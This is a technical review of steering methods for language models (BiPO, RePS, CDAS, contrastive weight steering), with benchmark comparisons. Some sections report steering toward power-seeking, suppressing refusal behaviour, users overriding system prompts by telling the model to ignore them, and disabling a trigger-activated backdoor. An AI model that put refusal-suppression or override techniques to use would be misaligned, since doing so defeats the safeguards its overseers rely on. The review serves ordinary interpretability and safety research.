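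Training under both signs did not prevent side effects. Kirk and colleagues ran twelve benchmarks, and most stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered score for multipliers between −1 and 1. Larger drops appeared at ±1.5. Damage that affects both answers equally does not change BiPO's loss. Another side effect, sycophancy, did reverse with the sign. It rose steadily with the warmth multiplier, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The vector may not be at fault, because fine-tuning a model to be warm also increases sycophancy. But if the warm answers in the training pairs were also more agreeable, the sign flip would have preserved that difference.

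### One sign against two

To isolate the second sign, Cao and colleagues trained further vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat with $d$ fixed at +1. This one-sided version still contrasts the two answers through the DPO loss. The average behavior scores were:

| Behavior | Training | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | One-sided | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.66 | 1.41 |
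| Power-seeking | Two-sided | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| Wealth-seeking | One-sided | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Wealth-seeking | Two-sided | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.59 | 1.45 |

Training in both directions widens the range by 28% for power-seeking and 16% for wealth-seeking. Subtracting the one-sided vectors still reverses their effect, although training never subtracted them. At −2, the one-sided power-seeking vector lowers the score from 1.67 to 1.25, well over half the distance to the minimum. So most of the reversal comes from the contrast between answers, and training with the second sign strengthens it.

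Compared with one-sided training, training in both directions increases the shift by a similar absolute amount at both ends, but by a larger percentage on the negative side. For power-seeking at ±2, the downward shift grows by 40% and the upward shift by 22%. For wealth-seeking, the figures are 52% and 9%. The larger relative gain on the negative side makes sense because the one-sided vector was not trained in that direction.

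All eight steered comparisons favor two-sided training, but they come from only two pairs of vectors, and Cao and colleagues give no error bars. If individual answers vary by about 0.8 points around the average, the difference between two averages over 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.08. In that case, the gain of 0.22 for power-seeking at +2 is fairly convincing, while the gain of 0.09 for wealth-seeking at +2 could be chance. The details of the setup probably affect the scores more than either gain. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) later reran BiPO with three random seeds in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* and got wealth-seeking scores of 1.40 at −2 and 3.98 at +2, a range of 2.58.

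The ablation measured only the target behavior, and the MMLU check included no one-sided vectors, so these results don't show whether training in both directions reduces side effects. The wider range could come from a purer direction or from a longer vector that changes all of the model's behavior more.

A two-sided loss penalizes even effects on the margin, which suggests splitting the scores into odd and even parts. At ±2, two-sided training increases the odd part of the power-seeking shift from 0.705 to 0.90, while the even part barely changes, from 0.285 to 0.31. For wealth-seeking, the odd part grows from 0.625 to 0.725 and the even part goes from 0.415 to 0.405. Training on both signs thus strengthened the reversible part without removing much of the rest. This is only a rough test, since the loss acts on the margin and not on GPT-4's scores. The scoring scale also creates some of the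 even part, because a model that starts at 1.67 can fall by only 0.67 but rise by 2.33.

### A LoRA that would not rescale

Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO with ordinary DPO on a LoRA. They trained a rank-8 adapter to prefer power-seeking answers, varied its scale and sign as they had the vector's, and scored the model on 100 questions. The adapter did not give graded control, and its scores covered a much narrower range than BiPO's.

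One-sided training cannot fully explain this result, because the one-sided *vector* did give graded control in both directions. An adapter that changes many matrices is also likely to have larger even effects than a vector added at one layer. The adapter was also trained for only two passes through the data, compared with 20 for the vector.

The LoRA may also have failed to reverse because of how its sign was flipped. Cao and colleagues write that they altered the direction and magnitude of the LoRA's parameters, which could mean multiplying both $B$ and $A$ by −1. That would leave their product $BA$ unchanged, so the adapter would act identically at −1 and +1, whatever it had learned. Multiplying only one of the two matrices would avoid this. The experiment also has no LoRA trained with BiPO's loss, so it can't show whether training with the second sign would have made the adapter reversible.

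### The test on Gemini

Turner and Kurzeja (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to make Gemini 1.5 more factual using BiPO, which they call BiDPO. Early evidence had suggested that CAA would not work on these models. They trained on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and kept 256 more for validation and 304 for testing. Before evaluating a vector, they rescaled it to about 5% of the typical length of an activation at that layer.

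In the first tests, on the original version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 16 points. A LoRA trained on the same 256 questions raised it by 17.8 points, and putting all of them into the prompt as worked examples raised it by only 4. Other vectors had a smaller effect on TruthfulQA, about 11 points, but preserved performance on a range of other multiple-choice tests. Even a single update on a single question produced a vector that raised TruthfulQA by 10.5 points and lowered MMLU by 1.0 point. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the vector helped only slightly on TruthfulQA and lowered MMLU.

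Most of this advantage disappeared when Google updated the models. On the new version, BiDPO reached 92.6%, up from 75% without steering, but prompting with 256 examples reached 95% and LoRA at least 95%. The 2.4-point gap is six or seven questions on a test of this size, so the vector was not clearly worse, but it no longer beat the methods anyone would try first. Combining it with LoRA no longer helped, a single question no longer gave a significant gain, and free-form answers got slightly worse.

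The vector gained about as much on the new version as on the old one. The main change was that the updated models learned far more from examples in a prompt. Cao and colleagues had also compared BiPO with prompting, but with at most ten examples. Prompting moved Llama-2's wealth-seeking score between 1.21 and 1.68, while the vector moved it between 1.14 and 2.59. The vector's lead over ten examples on an old 7B model is weak evidence of how it would compare with 256 examples on a newer, larger one.

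The vector's apparent early gain on HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognizes invented answers, came from a data error. Turner and Kurzeja later found that their copy of the data had the correct answer reversed for every question. If each question had two options, one apparent rise from 25% to 56% was really a fall from 75% to 44%. They concluded that the vectors at best left this ability intact. They also judged the multiple-choice versions of both TruthfulQA and HaluEval to be low quality, and thought the vector might only have taught Gemini to look for simple patterns in TruthfulQA. The same doubt applies to the 15 points that BiPO gained on Llama-2. Turner described the project's outcome as largely negative.

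### Two ablations with different answers

Turner and Kurzeja also trained vectors with ordinary DPO. Over a range of vector lengths, these affected the benchmarks much as the BiDPO vectors did, and they recommend plain DPO because it is simpler. The two ablations differ in several respects:

| | Cao and colleagues | Turner and Kurzeja |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemini 1.5 |
| Training answers | Complete written answers | Multiple-choice answers |
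| Measure | Persona scores in free text, both signs | Accuracy on benchmarks |
| Vector length | As training left it | Matched |
| Effect of the second sign | Range 16–28% wider | Almost none |

Two-sided training might look better in the table only because it produces longer vectors, which have a larger effect at the same multiplier. The Llama scores allow a partial check. If the two-sided vector were just a longer copy of the one-sided vector, scaling the one-sided vector by a single factor would reproduce the two-sided scores in both directions. By linear interpolation, the one-sided vector would match the two-sided score at +1 with a multiplier of about 1.3 for power-seeking and 1.1 for wealth-seeking. On the negative side, the factor would have to be at least 2, because two-sided vectors at −1 already match or beat one-sided vectors at −2 (1.20 against 1.25 for power-seeking, and 1.25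 for both with wealth-seeking). Length could therefore explain the gain from adding the vector, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gain from subtracting it.

This fits the difference in aims. Turner and Kurzeja wanted a more accurate model, so they had little use for a vector that made Gemini worse when reversed. If training with the second sign mainly improves the reversed vector, a benchmark that measures only one direction would not show most of the benefit.

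The kind of answer may also matter. BiDPO on Gemini trained on the gap between the scores of two multiple-choice options. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, there is no even part for a second sign to correct when the answer is a single token, but there could be one for the complete answers in the persona data.

Short training would also make the two methods give similar results, since their first updates are identical. The vector that gained 10.5 points from one update on one question would have been the same under ordinary DPO. One pass through 256 questions in batches of eight takes 32 updates, compared with about 3,200 in a full persona run on Llama. But Turner and Kurzeja sometimes made several passes, so this explanation depends on how long they trained the vectors in their ablation.

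The two results are probably compatible. The Gemini result is more relevant to someone who wants to push a model in only one direction, and it gives no reason to prefer BiPO over DPO. If the vector must work in both directions, as it did for Kirk and colleagues, the Llama result is modest evidence for including the second sign in training. Neither ablation compared off-target effects between vectors with equally strong effects on the target, so the claim that training under both signs gives a cleaner vector is still untested here.

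Later methods differ on whether to keep the sign flip. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) keeps it but trains the vector on the features of a sparse autoencoder. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops it, and steers a tutoring model toward one of seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking students to explain their reasoning. Its preference pairs compare the desired move with whichever other moves the model produced instead, and its loss is one-sided DPO plus a penalty on the vector's length. One-sided training suits this task because a hint has no opposite. If training also subtracted the hint vector, the subtraction would have to make praise, open questions and outright answers all more likely at once, and there is little reason to expect one direction to do that.

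## RePS and CDAS: other ways to train both directions

Many concepts, like the hint in PIVOT, have no opposite, so it is unclear what subtracting their vector should do. Two later methods still train in both directions but replace the subtraction. *Reference-free preference steering* (RePS) removes the vector's component from the activations, and *concept distributed alignment search* (CDAS) swaps that component between two prompts. Both have scores on AxBench.

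### What AxBench measures

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built the benchmark from short descriptions of concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model has to answer an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer, whether or not it fits. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three scales: how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean

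$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing.

For each concept, the steered model answers ten instructions at each of 14 coefficients. Five of the instructions determine the best coefficient, and the other five determine the method's score at that coefficient. Every method therefore runs at roughly its own best strength, which avoids the problem of unequal vector lengths that complicated the BiPO comparisons. But the benchmark penalizes only side effects that make an answer irrelevant or garbled, so a vector that also made the model more sycophantic would not score lower for it.

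The training data for each concept are 72 answers that contain it and 72 that don't. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the others, in reply to different instructions. A difference of means computed from these data therefore also contains the difference between the two writers. On average, difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, with an AUROC of 0.942 (0.5 is guessing), but its steering score was only 0.239, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept. Detection was not hard, since counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914. The low steering score is weak evidence of how difference of means would do with matched pairs.

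Sparse autoencoders scored even lower on steering, at 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels their features, so part of the problem was the choice of features.

### The RePS objective

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also built AxBench, introduced RePS in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They first added a plain answer to each instruction in the data that already had an answer with the concept. In one example, the instruction is to explain what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The plain answer gives a definition, while the answer with the concept compares a fixed asset to a protein and its role in a company to metabolism.

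Both answers now share an instruction, but they differ in more than the concept. Working biochemistry into a finance answer requires an analogy, so the vector could encode figurative language along with the concept.

Call the answer with the concept $y_c$ and the plain one $y$, and let $\ell$ be an answer's log-likelihood divided by its number of tokens. This division keeps long answers from counting more merely because they are long. For the positive direction, training draws a coefficient $\alpha$ at random from 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, adds $\alpha v$ to the activations, and computes

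$$\Delta^{+} = w^{+}\,\ell(y_c) - \ell(y)$$

For the negative direction, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - \frac{\max(h \cdot v,\, 0)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

and computes

$$\Delta^{-} = w^{-}\,\ell(y) - \ell(y_c)$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$.

The replacement, called *nulling*, removes a positive component along the vector and leaves a negative one unchanged. It brings a component of 3 to 0, whereas subtracting 10 units would bring it to −7, and it leaves a component of −2 as it is. For "mentions apple trees", nulling corresponds to the concept's absence, so no opposite is needed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the problem this avoids, in a model that computes each concept's contribution to the score of every possible next token. Subtracting that contribution lowers the scores of tokens that express the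 concept, but it also raises the scores of unrelated tokens for which the contribution is negative, and these can then dominate the text. Subtracting only the positive contributions prevents this.

The weights $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ come from the unsteered model:

$$w^{+} = \max\big(\log p_0(y) - \log p_0(y_c),\; 1\big)$$

and $w^{-}$ is the same with the two answers exchanged. If the plain answer has a log-likelihood of −100 and the one with the concept −250, then $w^{+} = 150$ and $w^{-} = 1$. "Reference-free" therefore means that the margin is no longer measured against the unsteered model, which still sets the weights.

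### Why not BiPO?

BiPO's loss depends on how much more likely steering makes each answer. Wu and colleagues argue that this keeps the steered model too close to the original. They expect BiPO to fail at drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming, because the original model gives such answers a very low probability.

In the example above, suppose that training has closed 50 of the 150 points between the two log-likelihoods. With BiPO's usual $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 5. The gradient on the vector is proportional to $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$, compared with 0.5 at the start, so training has nearly stopped while the answer with the concept is still 100 points less likely than the plain one. A 50-point change may be enough to change a persona, where both answers are plausible, but not to put biochemistry into a finance answer.

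Wu and colleagues also object that BiPO treats adding and subtracting as symmetric, although their data only include examples where a concept is present or absent.

### Scores for a single vector

These are the AxBench scores for steering vectors added at one layer. The Gemma-2 columns cover 500 concepts each, and the Gemma-3 column covers 100.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-27B |
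|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.547 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – |
| Likelihood training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.269 |

RePS outscores the other vectors in every setting, but outscores prompting only on the smallest model at layer 10. Its lead over likelihood training is 0.093 in that setting and 0.041 on the 27B model. Each score comes from a single training seed, and repeated runs on a small development set differed by up to 0.05, so the 0.041 lead could be noise. The Gemma-3 scores are higher partly because Wu and colleagues allowed longer answers and improved the training data.

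More flexible interventions did not help on large models. On Gemma-3-27B, a LoRA trained with RePS scored 0.982, well below the single vector.

Prompting has since lost its lead in some of these settings. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains the intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and this method outscored prompting on both Gemma-2 models at layer 20. *MetaSteer* (2026), which trains one steering system for many concepts at once, also outscored prompting, its strongest baseline, on AxBench.

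### Does the asymmetry explain the gain?

BiPO flips the sign and RePS does not, but RePS also drops the reference model, divides by length, reweights the answers and trains at many different strengths. Any of these could account for the gap in the table, so the gap isn't clear evidence against sign flips.

Training strength probably matters most. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO only at coefficients of +1 and −1, while the coefficients for RePS and likelihood training averaged 11. The original AxBench paper trained a vector by likelihood at a fixed coefficient of 1, which scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10. With sampled coefficients, likelihood training scored 0.663. At a coefficient of 1, BiPO scored higher than likelihood training, with 0.199 against 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.217 against 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The comparison is rough because the two papers tuned their vectors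 differently, but it doesn't support the idea that the sign flip was BiPO's main handicap.

BiPO's directions probably work for a gentle push but less well when the push is ten times stronger. Short vectors alone would not explain the result, because the test allowed coefficients of up to 10. Training BiPO with sampled coefficients would test whether the change in strength is the problem, but the comparison does not include this version.

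RePS itself includes a better test of symmetry. Nulling makes sense only for a vector, so for LoRA, Wu and colleagues used randomly drawn negative coefficients in the negative direction, which is a true sign flip. Over the four Gemma-2 settings, RePS's average improvement on likelihood training was similar with the asymmetry (0.070 for a nulled vector) and without it (0.074 for a sign-flipped LoRA).

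The printed formula suggests why the negative half might make little difference to steering. In the running example, both answers have 100 tokens, so $\Delta^{+} = 150 \times (-2.5) + 1 = -374$ at the start. The loss is nearly linear at such negative values, and it remains so throughout training. Even if steering lowered the plain answer's $\ell$ to −3, the margin would turn positive only once the model gave the other answer's tokens an average probability of about 98%. The positive half therefore amounts to likelihood training on $y_c$ with a slight push against $y$.

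If nulling changes little at first, $\Delta^{-}$ starts at 1.5, and its effect on the vector is weighted by $\sigma(-1.5) = 0.18$. The likelihood of $y_c$ in the positive half has a weight of 150, about 800 times as much. This ratio assumes that the weights are differences between whole-answer log-likelihoods, as in the formula. If the code computed them per token, $w^{+}$ would be 1.5 and the ratio about 8, which would give the negative half some influence.

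Wu and colleagues' comparison of the finished vectors fits this account. For the same concept, RePS and likelihood training produced vectors with high cosine similarity that raised or lowered mostly the same tokens. The vectors differed more when applied too strongly. At a coefficient of 40, a RePS vector for enjoyable experiences produced disjointed but recognizable phrases about joy and sunshine, while the likelihood vector produced scattered words and commas.

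The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from Wu and colleagues, who tried training RePS without the negative direction and rejected that version because it did worse in their development tests. They give no figures, and the tests used only three concepts.

### Suppressing a concept

The negative direction might matter more when the goal is to keep a concept out. To test this, Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask for the concept and replaced the concept score $c$ with $2 - c$. They suppressed concepts by subtracting the vector, even though RePS had trained it with nulling.

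| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Likelihood training | 1.211 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Although likelihood training never used a negative coefficient, its vectors suppressed concepts slightly better than RePS vectors on the Gemma-2 models. On the larger models, RePS leads by 0.123 and 0.091 in suppressing concepts, but by only 0.011 and 0.041 in adding them. This resembles the BiPO ablation on Llama, where training with the second sign helped mainly when the vector was subtracted. Here, however, the two methods also differ in how they train with a positive coefficient.

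Prompting was the best way to suppress a concept when users didn't try to undo it. Wu and colleagues then trained vectors for 20 rules about form, such as using emojis or answering only in Spanish, and had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, the suppression score was 0.427 with the system prompt before the user's message and 0.171 with it after. Likelihood vectors scored 0.728 and RePS vectors 0.870. Users can't override a vector with text the way they can override a prompt. The vectors worked well on emojis and foreign languages but poorly on the past tense and the passive voice, which are common in ordinary answers.

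### Training only the positive half

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, kept the positive half of RePS and dropped the negative one, since they only wanted to add concepts. They also stopped drawing the coefficient at random. Training now learned it together with the vector, so users no longer had to search for a good value for each concept. The AxBench scores were:

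| Training | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, sampled coefficients | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Likelihood, learned coefficient | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| RePS, both halves, sampled coefficients | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| RePS, positive half, learned coefficient | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |

Vectors trained without the negative half of RePS did about as well as full RePS or slightly better. They scored 0.006 lower on Gemma-2-9B, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. When Bao and colleagues reran full RePS on that model with ten different splits of the test instructions, its score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with an average of 0.877.

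The learned coefficient, however, could be hiding a drop in score from removing the negative half. It raised the score of likelihood training by 0.073, 0.033 and 0.121 on the three models. If it helped the RePS loss as much, the positive half with sampled coefficients would have scored about 0.70, 0.85 and 0.86, or 0.04 to 0.09 below full RePS. This correction is crude, because a better loss may leave less room for improvement, but it shows that the negative half could still help, as the development tests of Wu and colleagues suggested. The study does establish that a vector can reach the same scores without any training in the negative direction.

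The same study shows that steering methods with good AxBench scores can still badly damage a model's performance on other tasks. Bao and colleagues gave steered models a shortened version of the GSM8K mathematics test and averaged the results over 50 concepts. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 4.2% with the positive-half vectors, 8.6% with likelihood vectors and 88.6% with steering prompts. Accuracy fell partly because of how the models formatted their answers. For example, a model steered toward programming sometimes wrote correct code for the calculation but never stated the result. Halving the coefficient raised accuracy to 59.1%.

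The choice of which tokens to steer made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Bao and colleagues trained another version that changes only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.905 on AxBench, about the same as the 0.886 for the vector added at every token, but its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 66.8%, compared with 4.2%. It also steered less on those long prompts, with a concept score of 0.608 against 1.348, so some of its accuracy advantage came from weaker steering. On Qwen2.5-32B, the concept scores were closer, at 1.023 for four tokens and 1.276 for all tokens, while accuracy was 79.2% and 6.9% respectively.

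The four-token and every-token vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities below 0.25, so two nearly unrelated directions could add that concept about equally well. Braun found something similar with vectors from different prompt formats.

### CDAS: swapping a component between prompts

In *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame the damage from RePS and similar methods on losses that force a chosen answer on the model. Their alternative, CDAS, is designed to find a direction the model already uses for the concept. It builds on *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method for locating the part of a model's activations that carries a given variable.

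Training uses two versions of a prompt, a plain one $x$ and one that calls for the concept, $x_c$. The model reads both. Let $w$ be a direction of length one, $h$ an activation from the prompt that is to be changed, and $h_s$ an activation from the other prompt. An *interchange intervention* replaces $h$ with

$$h + \big(w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h\big)\, w$$

This replaces $h$'s component along $w$ with the other prompt's and leaves everything at right angles to $w$ unchanged. If the component is 0.5 on the plain prompt and 3 on the prompt with the concept, the swap adds $2.5w$ to $h$ on the plain prompt and subtracts $2.5w$ on the other.

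So CDAS trains one direction under both signs, with coefficients from the model's own activations. It also cancels shared content in a simple way. If $w$ pointed along something equally present in both prompts, such as their topic, the bracket would be zero and the swap would do nothing, so such a direction can't lower the loss. The cancellation doesn't remove anything else that the request for the concept changes in the activations, and neither does a difference of means.

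The loss compares the model's predictions after a swap with its natural predictions on the other prompt:

$$\mathrm{JS}\big(\text{plain prompt, concept swapped in} \;\Vert\; \text{concept prompt}\big) + \mathrm{JS}\big(\text{concept prompt, concept swapped out} \;\Vert\; \text{plain prompt}\big)$$

It averages the first term over the tokens of the answer with the concept, and the second over those of the plain answer. JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are. With $m$ as their average, it is

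$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference in log-probability under the distribution named first. JS is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69.

At each position, CDAS compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a preference loss depends only on the likelihoods of two answers. A swap that made the text less fluent would raise the CDAS loss under either sign, even if it lowered the likelihood of both answers by the same factor, which would leave BiPO's loss unchanged. But CDAS uses the prompted model as its target, so if asking for a concept also makes answers longer or more flowery, the loss rewards a direction that does the same.

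On AxBench, results depended heavily on the coefficient:

| Setting | CDAS, coefficient 1 | CDAS, tuned coefficient | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.121 | 0.631 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.127 | 0.608 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.238 | 0.992 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.120 | 0.518 | 0.624 |

With a tuned coefficient, CDAS clearly beats RePS in one setting, ties in another and loses in two. With a coefficient of 1, it scores below even the difference of means in all four. Bao and colleagues argue that a main advantage of CDAS is that it needs no hand-tuned coefficient and is less likely to push activations outside their normal range. These scores don't support either claim for adding concepts. They suggest that the amount of a concept naturally present along one direction is too small to steer with, so users have to amplify it.

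### Refusal and a backdoor

CDAS did much better on refusal, which comes closer to having two poles. Bao and colleagues trained vectors to make a model refuse and, in reverse, to stop it from refusing. All the methods could induce refusal, with scores of 83 to 100 out of 100. They differed in how well they suppressed it and in what this did to MMLU accuracy:

| Model | Suppression, CDAS | Suppression, RePS | Suppression, difference of means | MMLU change, CDAS | MMLU change, RePS | MMLU change, difference of means |
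|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 30 | 84 | 23 | −0.01 | −2.46 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 80 | 16 | +0.20 | −35.57 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84 | 75 | 6 | +0.05 | −20.24 | 0.00 |

The difference of means left MMLU intact but barely suppressed refusal, so its low side effects prove little. The same caveat applies to CDAS on Phi-3.5-mini. But on the two Llama models, CDAS suppressed refusal more than RePS did and left MMLU unchanged, while RePS lowered it by 20 to 36 points. TruthfulQA scores followed the same pattern, changing by +0.61 and −2.57 with CDAS and by −26.99 and −22.40 with RePS. A weaker effect on refusal can't explain CDAS's smaller side effects on these models, so they are better evidence of clean steering than any AxBench score.

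It is harder to say why CDAS was cleaner. Plain DAS also swaps components and left MMLU intact, but its suppression score was 6 at most. The swap alone was therefore not enough, and the difference must come from how CDAS trains the direction. The cause could be training in both directions, comparing whole distributions, or the combination. Training in both directions clearly doesn't make a method clean by itself, since RePS does it too.

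Bao and colleagues also tried to disable a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a model shows when its input contains a trigger. They trained the vector on prompts meant to provoke the behavior without the trigger. With CDAS at layer 16, the behavior appeared on 0.58% of new prompts of this kind and on 6.68% of prompts with the trigger. CDAS raised the model's score on a shortened MMLU by 2.63 points, while RePS lowered it by 6.00. On a shortened version of ARC, a science test, CDAS lost 3 points and RePS lost 2, so CDAS did not have the same large advantage on every measure here that it had on refusal.

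## Contrastive weight steering: subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

RePS and CDAS each train one vector for use in both directions. *Contrastive weight steering* trains two changes to a model's weights, one toward each of two opposite behaviors, then subtracts one from the other. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) introduced the method for cases where developers can judge a model's behavior only on a narrow set of simple questions but want the steering to carry over to harder ones.

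### The recipe

To build a direction for sycophancy, starting from a model with weights $\theta_0$:

1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt that requests sycophantic answers, and save the answers.
2. Do the same with a system prompt that requests the opposite.
3. Delete the system prompts from both sets.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, which gives the weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
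5. Compute $w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$ and steer by using the weights $\theta_0 + \alpha w$.

Step 3 forces the behavior into the weights. If the system prompt were still in place, the model would already give these answers and training would have little to change. The resulting vector also works on models fine-tuned from $\theta_0$ for other purposes, and it adds no computation when the model runs.

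The method builds on *task vectors*. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Ilharco et al. added these vectors to give a model new skills and subtracted them to remove unwanted behavior, such as generating toxic text.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same construction for writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, a few months before Fierro and Roger. They took the difference between the weights of models trained on contrasting styles and added it to a base model at an adjustable strength.

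### What cancels, and what a task vector keeps

Each fine-tune teaches the model some things that the other one teaches too, such as the topics of the questions and the usual length of an answer. Call this shared drift $c$, and call the rest of the two changes $d_+$ and $d_-$:

$$\theta_+ = \theta_0 + c + d_+, \qquad \theta_- = \theta_0 + c + d_-$$

The contrastive vector is then $w = d_+ - d_-$. The ordinary task vector $\theta_+ - \theta_0$ equals $c + d_+$, so it keeps all of the shared drift. As with the difference of means, any other difference between the two sets of answers stays in $w$.

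The shared part can be large. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, on 10,000 dialogues each for the high and low ends of five personality traits, and computed an ordinary task vector from each run. All ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, although unrelated directions in a space of eight billion dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles. Adding a vector moved its trait the right way. Subtracting one often did not, as these scores on a five-point scale show:

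| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting low-trait vectors lowered all five scores, though it should have raised them. Sun and colleagues write that the scores rose, which is inconsistent with their own numbers. If shared and trait-specific effects add up, subtracting the shared part lowered the scores by an average of 1.0 point, while the trait-specific part moved them by only 0.45. The models also began responding that, as an AI, they had no feelings. Sun and colleagues suspect that subtraction removed general conversational ability along with the trait. A contrastive vector, the high-trait vector minus the low-trait vector, should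 cancel much of the shared part.

### Two changes or one

A sign-flipped intervention has to serve both poles at once. In contrastive weight steering, each fine-tune has only one job, and neither run depends on the other. For the first training step this makes no difference. Suppose both methods use the likelihood loss and plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ on the full weights. Write the gradients of the two log-likelihoods at $\theta_0$ as $s + d$ and $s - d$, where $s$ is the pull that both sets of answers share. One step of each fine-tune gives

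$$w = \eta(s + d) - \eta(s - d) = 2\eta d$$

which is also the first step of sign-flipped training.

The methods part ways at the second step. Let $H_+$ and $H_-$ be the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. After two steps, the separate fine-tunes give

$$w = 4\eta d + \eta^2\big[(H_+ - H_-)\,s + (H_+ + H_-)\,d\big]$$

while sign-flipped training gives

$$v = 4\eta d + 2\eta^2 (H_+ + H_-)\,d$$

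The shared pull $s$ has come back into $w$ but not into $v$. Each separate fine-tune actually moves along $s$, and the two sets of answers may respond differently once it has moved. Sign-flipped training cancels $s$ before every step, so it never goes there. (Shared effects that don't reverse with the sign can still get in.)

Shared content can also remain in $w$ if the two runs stop at different points. If the positive fine-tune adds three units of chattiness and the negative fine-tune adds four, $w$ contains minus one unit. Fierro and Roger chose the amount of training that minimized the loss on held-out data, and that amount may differ between the two runs. With LoRA, the two runs should also start from the same random values of $A$. Otherwise the shared changes end up in different low-rank subspaces, and the subtraction removes them less exactly.

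Contrastive weight steering does come with one exact guarantee about reversibility, but it applies at the wrong place. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$. Then

$$\bar\theta + \tfrac12 w = \theta_+, \qquad \bar\theta - \tfrac12 w = \theta_-$$

Adding half of $w$ to the average model $\bar\theta$ gives the model trained toward one pole, and subtracting half gives the model trained toward the other. But users start from $\theta_0$, which usually differs from $\bar\theta$ by at least the shared drift, and training never evaluates $\theta_0 + w$ or $\theta_0 - w$. Sign-flipped training runs the model on both sides of $\theta_0$, so the loss rises if the behavior fails to reverse on the training examples. It can't guarantee that the loss gets low or that the reversal carries over to new questions.

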